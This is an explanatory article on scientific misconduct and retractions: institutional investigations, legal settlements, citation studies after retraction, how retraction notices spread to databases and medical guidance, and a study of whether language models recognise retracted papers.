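An institution that investigates its own staff has a conflict of interest, because a finding of misconduct can damage its reputation and deprive it of a productive researcher. Two of the universities, Kurume and Keio, also publish journals that had printed papers by the pair. Kurume's journal had apparently assessed only one of the pair's 16 papers in it, and Keio's only two of 13, even though both universities had recommended retracting some of the papers they reviewed.

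The US rule bars investigators who have a personal, professional or financial conflict of interest involving the people in the case, but it doesn't address the institution's own interest in the outcome.

### Judging people and judging papers

Employers can reply that they were judging their staff's conduct, not the reliability of the papers. Grey and colleagues accept that this probably explains much of the disagreement. In its first investigation, for example, Keio examined 17 papers with fabricated data, but only to determine whether Iwamoto had taken part in the fabrication. It concluded that he had not. It also found that since about 2005 he and Sato had been listing authors who had not contributed, but it did not recommend telling the journals.

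This is a fair reason not to punish someone, but a poor reason to leave journals uninformed. The US rule has a similar gap. If the committee recommends a finding of misconduct, the investigation report must identify which publications need correction or retraction. The rule doesn't require this when the committee recommends no finding, even though the papers may be just as unreliable.

The difference also means that publishers should not treat an employer's silence as approval. One journal's editorial board recommended retracting ten of the Sato and Iwamoto papers, but the publisher refused because the institution had not investigated further.

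Employers sometimes find misconduct by their own staff despite conflicts of interest. US employers found it in about two thirds of the investigated cases that ORI closed in 2025, and the University of Maryland, Baltimore, had to press journals to act on its findings. The two-thirds figure doesn't count any deserving complaints that employers dismissed before an investigation. Sato and Iwamoto's case is extreme, and the people who studied it were the ones who had complained.

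### Dana-Farber and Stanford

The government can also make an institution pay for its researchers' faults. Sholto David, a molecular biologist, wrote a blog post about apparently manipulated images in papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. The institute then sought to retract six papers and correct 31, and it agreed to pay $15 million to settle fraud allegations, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute to Pay $15 Million to Settle Fraud Allegations*.

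In April 2024 David sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over public money obtained by false statements. The institute agreed to pay $15 million, and David receives 17.5% of that, or $2,625,000. According to the Justice Department's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations*, the institute admitted that researchers had used six NIH grants for work that led to 14 papers with misrepresented or duplicated images and data, and that a supervising researcher had not overseen them properly. Another researcher had won four grants with applications that discussed a faulty paper without disclosing its problems.

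The institute settled without a finding of liability and received credit for cooperating. The settlement is still a much larger penalty than ORI normally imposes. It gives institutions a financial reason to check their papers, and gives sleuths a possible reward for finding faults in federally funded work. The reward could also encourage weak claims, although whistleblowers are paid only if the government recovers money.

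Senior scientists can lose a post without being found guilty of misconduct. Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a neuroscientist, announced in July 2023 that he would resign as president of Stanford University. A scientific panel had found that people in laboratories he ran had apparently manipulated data in several papers. The panel did not find that he had taken part or known about it at the time, but criticised him for failing to correct the record decisively. He agreed to retract three papers and correct two others. He remained a professor, and in 2024 he became chief executive of Xaira, a drug company that started with more than $1 billion.

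### China and the rewards for publishing

For years, Chinese universities and hospitals based promotion largely on how many papers staff published in indexed journals, and many paid cash bonuses for them. This gave busy hospital doctors with no laboratory a strong reason to buy papers. In 2020 the government told institutions to stop paying cash for papers and to rely less on publication counts. In November 2023, after the mass retractions at Hindawi, the education ministry ordered universities to report their retracted papers and investigate misconduct.

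In July 2026, Retraction Watch reported that China's National Health Commission had disclosed 28 cases involving fabricated data, trade in papers and guest authorship (listing someone who did not contribute). That is more than three times the number of findings ORI made in 2024 and 2025 together, though the two bodies do different jobs. In October, Retraction Watch reported that China was intensifying its crackdown. Punishing buyers may deter some people, but others will still be tempted if their promotion depends on publishing more papers than they can honestly produce.

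Funders can also limit the advantage of submitting many applications. NIH now accepts no more than six applications a year naming the same lead researcher, partly because AI tools had increased the number it received. It also refuses to consider applications that AI has substantially developed.

### What happens to careers

Walsh and colleagues say that authors routinely resist retraction because they fear for their careers. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger found some basis for this fear in *The Career Effects of Scandal* (2017). After a retraction, citations of a scientist's earlier papers fell by about 10% compared with those of similar scientists. Eminent scientists' citations fell more than others' when the cause was misconduct, but not when it was an honest mistake.

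Within a team, however, junior members may suffer most. In *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (2019), Jin, Jones and colleagues found that eminent co-authors of a retracted paper lost few citations to their earlier work, while less eminent ones lost many, especially if they had worked with someone eminent. Readers who don't know who was at fault may give the benefit of the doubt to whoever has the longer record. A retraction notice that makes clear who was not responsible could therefore help junior co-authors most.

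In *Characterizing the Effect of Retractions on Publishing Careers*, Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2025) found that authors often stopped publishing after a retraction, particularly if they had little experience or the case attracted wide attention. Some may have been planning to leave research anyway, and others may have lost their jobs because of the misconduct rather than the retraction. Those who continued to publish formed more collaborations than similar authors without a retraction.

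Under the US rule, institutions must, if asked, make reasonable efforts to restore the reputation of someone they accused but did not find guilty. The rule does not require this for co-authors whom nobody accused, even though their names are on the same retracted paper.

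## Does a retraction stop a paper from being used?

A retraction reduces the use of a paper but rarely ends it. In the second year after retraction, biomedical papers receive about half as many citations as other papers from the same journal and year. Only about one in 20 citations made after a retraction mentions it. Many database records and PDF copies carry no warning. England's medical guidance body took nearly two years to replace guidance that relied on a retracted trial.

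### Why a falling count needs a comparison group

Simple counts show that retracted papers are often still cited. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* reports that 462 of 515 retracted articles (90%) were cited after retraction. Zhu and colleagues found that about 70% of retracted microRNA papers were cited after retraction, and about 30% were cited more often after retraction than before.

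These counts don't show whether the retractions made any difference. Citations to a typical paper rise for a few years, then decline as newer work replaces it. Citations to a paper retracted at its peak will therefore fall even if nobody notices the retraction, while citations to one retracted early may keep rising, only more slowly than they would have. Journals typically retracted the microRNA papers within about two years, so some of the 30% may be such cases. To separate the effect of a notice from the effect of age, researchers need to compare retracted papers with similar papers that have no notice.

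Hugo Studd, Alison Avenell, Andrew Grey and Mark Bolland made such a comparison in a 2026 preprint, described in Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds*. They tracked citations to the 172 trials in Grey's 2019 complaint and to a set of control articles. All the trials were by the group of Zatollah Asemi, a nutrition researcher in Iran. Journals had retracted 23 of them, published expressions of concern on 38 and other notices on 41, and left 70 unmarked.

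Citations to papers with and without notices followed much the same course. They rose steadily, peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined at similar rates. The notices appeared an average of 60 months after publication, close to the peak, so anyone who looked only at the trials with notices would have seen citations fall afterwards and might have attributed the decline to the notices.

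The four researchers think the result applies generally, because the trials appeared in 65 journals. Jodi Schneider, who directs the Information Quality Lab at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is less convinced. In a comment below the article, the researchers replied that people should treat the result as general until someone presents evidence against this. Studies of other retracted papers provide such evidence.

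### What other samples show

*Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) compared 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with unretracted papers from the same journal and year. In each of the five years before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others. They received 0.66 times as many in the first year after retraction and 0.47 times as many in the second, so the ratio fell by almost two thirds. They still received about two citations each in that second year. Some citations soon after a retraction come from papers already in press, whose authors had little chance to react.

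*Assessing the impact of retraction on the citation of randomized controlled trial reports* examined monthly citations to 218 retracted medical trials. Citations dropped 22.9% below the expected level in the first month after retraction, then fell by a further 1.9% a month, while matched trials showed no significant change. The paper reports a total reduction of 45.7% after a year, which is the sum of the first drop and 12 monthly falls. But each monthly fall is a percentage of an already reduced number, so the total reduction is closer to 39%.

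Two anaesthetists whose frauds made the news, Yoshitaka Fujii and Joachim Boldt, wrote 154 of the 218 trials. Citations to their trials dropped immediately by about 48%. Citations to the other 64 showed no significant immediate drop but declined by 1.8% a month, or about 35% over two years. A decline that gradual would be hard to detect in Asemi's 23 retracted trials, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

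Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, matched 5,256 retracted papers with unretracted ones that had the same number of citations up to the year of retraction. Highly cited papers lost more citations after retraction. Their percentage loss also tended to be larger, though some of those differences could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people pass on news of a retraction mainly to those who already know the paper. Few people know an obscure paper, so someone who finds it later may never hear that it was retracted.

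### Who cites retracted papers

Citing a retracted paper can be proper, for instance in an article about fraud. But an earlier analysis that Mohasel Arjomandi cites found that only 5.4% of later citations in PubMed Central mentioned the retraction. Most of the citing authors presumably did not know about it or did not see it as a problem.

Mohasel Arjomandi found that about one in 200 biomedical papers from 2000 to 2023 cited a paper that had been retracted in an earlier year. The rate was nearly the same for NIH-funded research as for other research.

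Some integrity tools flag manuscripts that cite retracted work, and Mohasel Arjomandi tested how well such citations predict a later retraction. The study covered 10.5 million biomedical papers that were unretracted in January 2024. By October 2026, journals had retracted 0.27% of those that cited retracted work and 0.035% of those that didn't. Among papers from the same journal and year, those that cited retracted work had roughly three times the odds of a later retraction. Still, 84% of the papers later retracted cited no retracted work, and journals retracted only nine of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references. A retracted reference is therefore a reason to check a paper, but weak evidence against its authors.

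### From the journal to the reference manager

A researcher usually finds a paper through a database or a saved file, not on the journal's website. The warning has to reach those places too. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a set of voluntary recommendations from a US standards organisation, describes how this should happen:

1. The publisher adds "RETRACTED:" to the paper's title, puts a watermark on the PDF, and links the paper and the notice to each other. The colon prevents confusion with, for example, a dental paper on "Retracted Teeth".
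2. The publisher sends the new status, in a form computers can read, to the databases and archives that received the original paper.
3. The databases display the status and include it in any reference that a user downloads.

EndNote and Zotero, two reference managers in which researchers store the papers they plan to cite, warn users if a journal has retracted a paper they saved.

The warning can get lost at any of these points. Caitlin Bakker, a librarian at the University of Regina who co-chaired the NISO group, and colleagues searched 11 databases and other sources for 441 retracted public health papers. They found more than 2,800 records of these papers, and fewer than half showed the retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *‘A threat to the integrity of scientific publishing’* (2024). Fewer than 5% of the papers were marked as retracted in every source that listed them.

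*NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice* (Bakker, 2025) reports that 13% of the web versions of the retracted papers had no retraction notice, compared with 57% of the PDFs. A reader who opens the web version will therefore usually see a warning, but one who receives the PDF from a colleague often won't. A PDF saved before the retraction has no warning.

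Some databases mark retractions much more reliably than others. In the study of monthly citations, PubMed had marked 362 of the 383 retracted trials it listed (95%). The general indexes often disagree. *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing* combined the retraction lists of Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science, which gave 49,924 publications. The sources disagreed on 21% of these. All four listed only 3% as retracted, partly because an index can't mark a paper it doesn't cover.

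Readers can miss a retraction even when a database records it correctly. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article about the Asemi trials described downloading the references for 47 retracted papers from Web of Science in one batch. The retractions appeared only in the article-type field, and EndNote gave no alert.

Expressions of concern are even easier to miss. NISO notes that publishers generally don't change the title or add a watermark to the PDF, so a saved copy looks like any other paper. This may partly explain why such notices made so little difference to citations of Asemi's trials.

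Bakker's sample dates from 2023, before NISO published its recommendations, so it can't show whether they have helped. In June 2025 a NISO committee was still answering questions about how to implement them and trying to get more organisations to adopt them.

### Retracted trials in medical guidance

A retracted trial can still affect patients through a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials into one estimate. The trial's numbers stay in that estimate until someone recalculates it without them, and doctors who rely on it may never look at the trial.

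*Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, by Xu, Fan and colleagues, identified 847 systematic reviews that had included results from retracted trials. Removing those trials from 3,902 meta-analyses reversed the direction of the treatment's apparent effect in 8.4% of them and changed whether the result was statistically significant in 16.0%. Meta-analyses of few trials were the most likely to change. The study also found 157 guideline documents that used evidence from 68 reviews whose conclusions the retracted trials had distorted. Some reviewers may have finished before the trials were retracted, and using a distorted review does not necessarily make a guideline's advice wrong.

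A correction can take years, as it did for the foetal pillow, a silicone balloon that lifts the baby's head before an emergency caesarean late in labour. Shivantha and colleagues report that guidelines on its use changed after the retraction of the trial that dominated the meta-analysis, five years after someone first raised concerns.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for England's health service, had relied on the same trial. In June 2023 NICE (2023) announced that a journal had retracted a 2016 paper its committee had used, and that the committee would discuss the topic again. In September 2024 NICE (2024) withdrew its guidance on the procedure because the main evidence for it had been retracted. In the replacement, dated 23 April 2025, 22 months after the first announcement, NICE (2025) says that journals have retracted several of the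 supporting publications, and asks for more research on safety and on how the balloon compares with other options. But most of the five years probably passed before the retraction, when anyone who checked the trial's status would have seen no problem.

Retractions have also weakened the case for giving progesterone or similar hormones, called progestogens, to women who have had repeated miscarriages. An earlier Cochrane review estimated that this reduced the risk of miscarriage by 27%, according to an NHS summary. The plausible range ran from a 46% reduction to no effect. Cochrane's latest update, *Progestogen for preventing miscarriage in women with recurrent miscarriage of unclear etiology*, says that previous versions of the review included two trials that journals have since retracted.

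Skyscape's *Progestogen for Preventing Miscarriage in Women with Recurrent Miscarriage* appears to give results from this update. Across eight trials with 1,276 women, the estimated reduction was 9%, with a range from a 24% reduction to a 7% increase. Cochrane describes this as little to no difference. The retractions may not explain the whole change, because the reviewers also searched for new trials and screened all of them for trustworthiness.

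In the 2019 version, Cochrane's reviewers set aside one of the trials because a journal was investigating it, without waiting for the outcome. Few others seem to check so carefully. In *An investigation into the impact and implications of published papers from retracted research*, Avenell, Stewart and colleagues (2019) examined 68 reviews, guidelines and trials that had cited 12 trial reports by one group, all eventually retracted for misconduct. They judged that the findings of 13 guidelines and reviews would probably change without the 12 reports. By 2018, only one of the 68 publications appeared to have been reassessed. The blog post *Does identification of misconduct in studies affect medical guidelines?* quotes these results.

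### Do language models know?

Researchers increasingly ask chatbots to find and summarise papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (April 2026), Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield gave three models that anyone can download (GPT-OSS 120B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B) the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted.

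The models had a good chance of having learned about the retractions, because the papers had attracted a lot of attention online and journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT-OSS recognised 29 of the 161 papers as retracted (18%), Gemma 25 (16%) and DeepSeek 19 (12%). For 125 of the papers, no model recognised the retraction. When a model recognised a retraction, the reason it gave was often wrong. For example, when asked about a paper on superconductivity, Gemma mentioned fabricated data, a reason that was not in the official notice.

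Among 34,070 articles that journals had not retracted, the models wrongly reported a retraction 55 times when given the full text and 28 times when given only the title and abstract. These low counts are weak evidence that the models can tell retracted articles from others, because a model that always answered "no" would make no such errors. With the full text, the models also failed to give a usable answer in nearly half of cases.

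The models ran offline, so the test does not show how well a chatbot with web search would do. Such a chatbot can detect a retraction if it looks up the paper's status and finds a page with a warning. Thelwall's test gives slight evidence that clear labels help. Three articles in the comparison set turned out to be retracted, with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Given the full text, the models correctly identified them as retracted in eight out of nine attempts.
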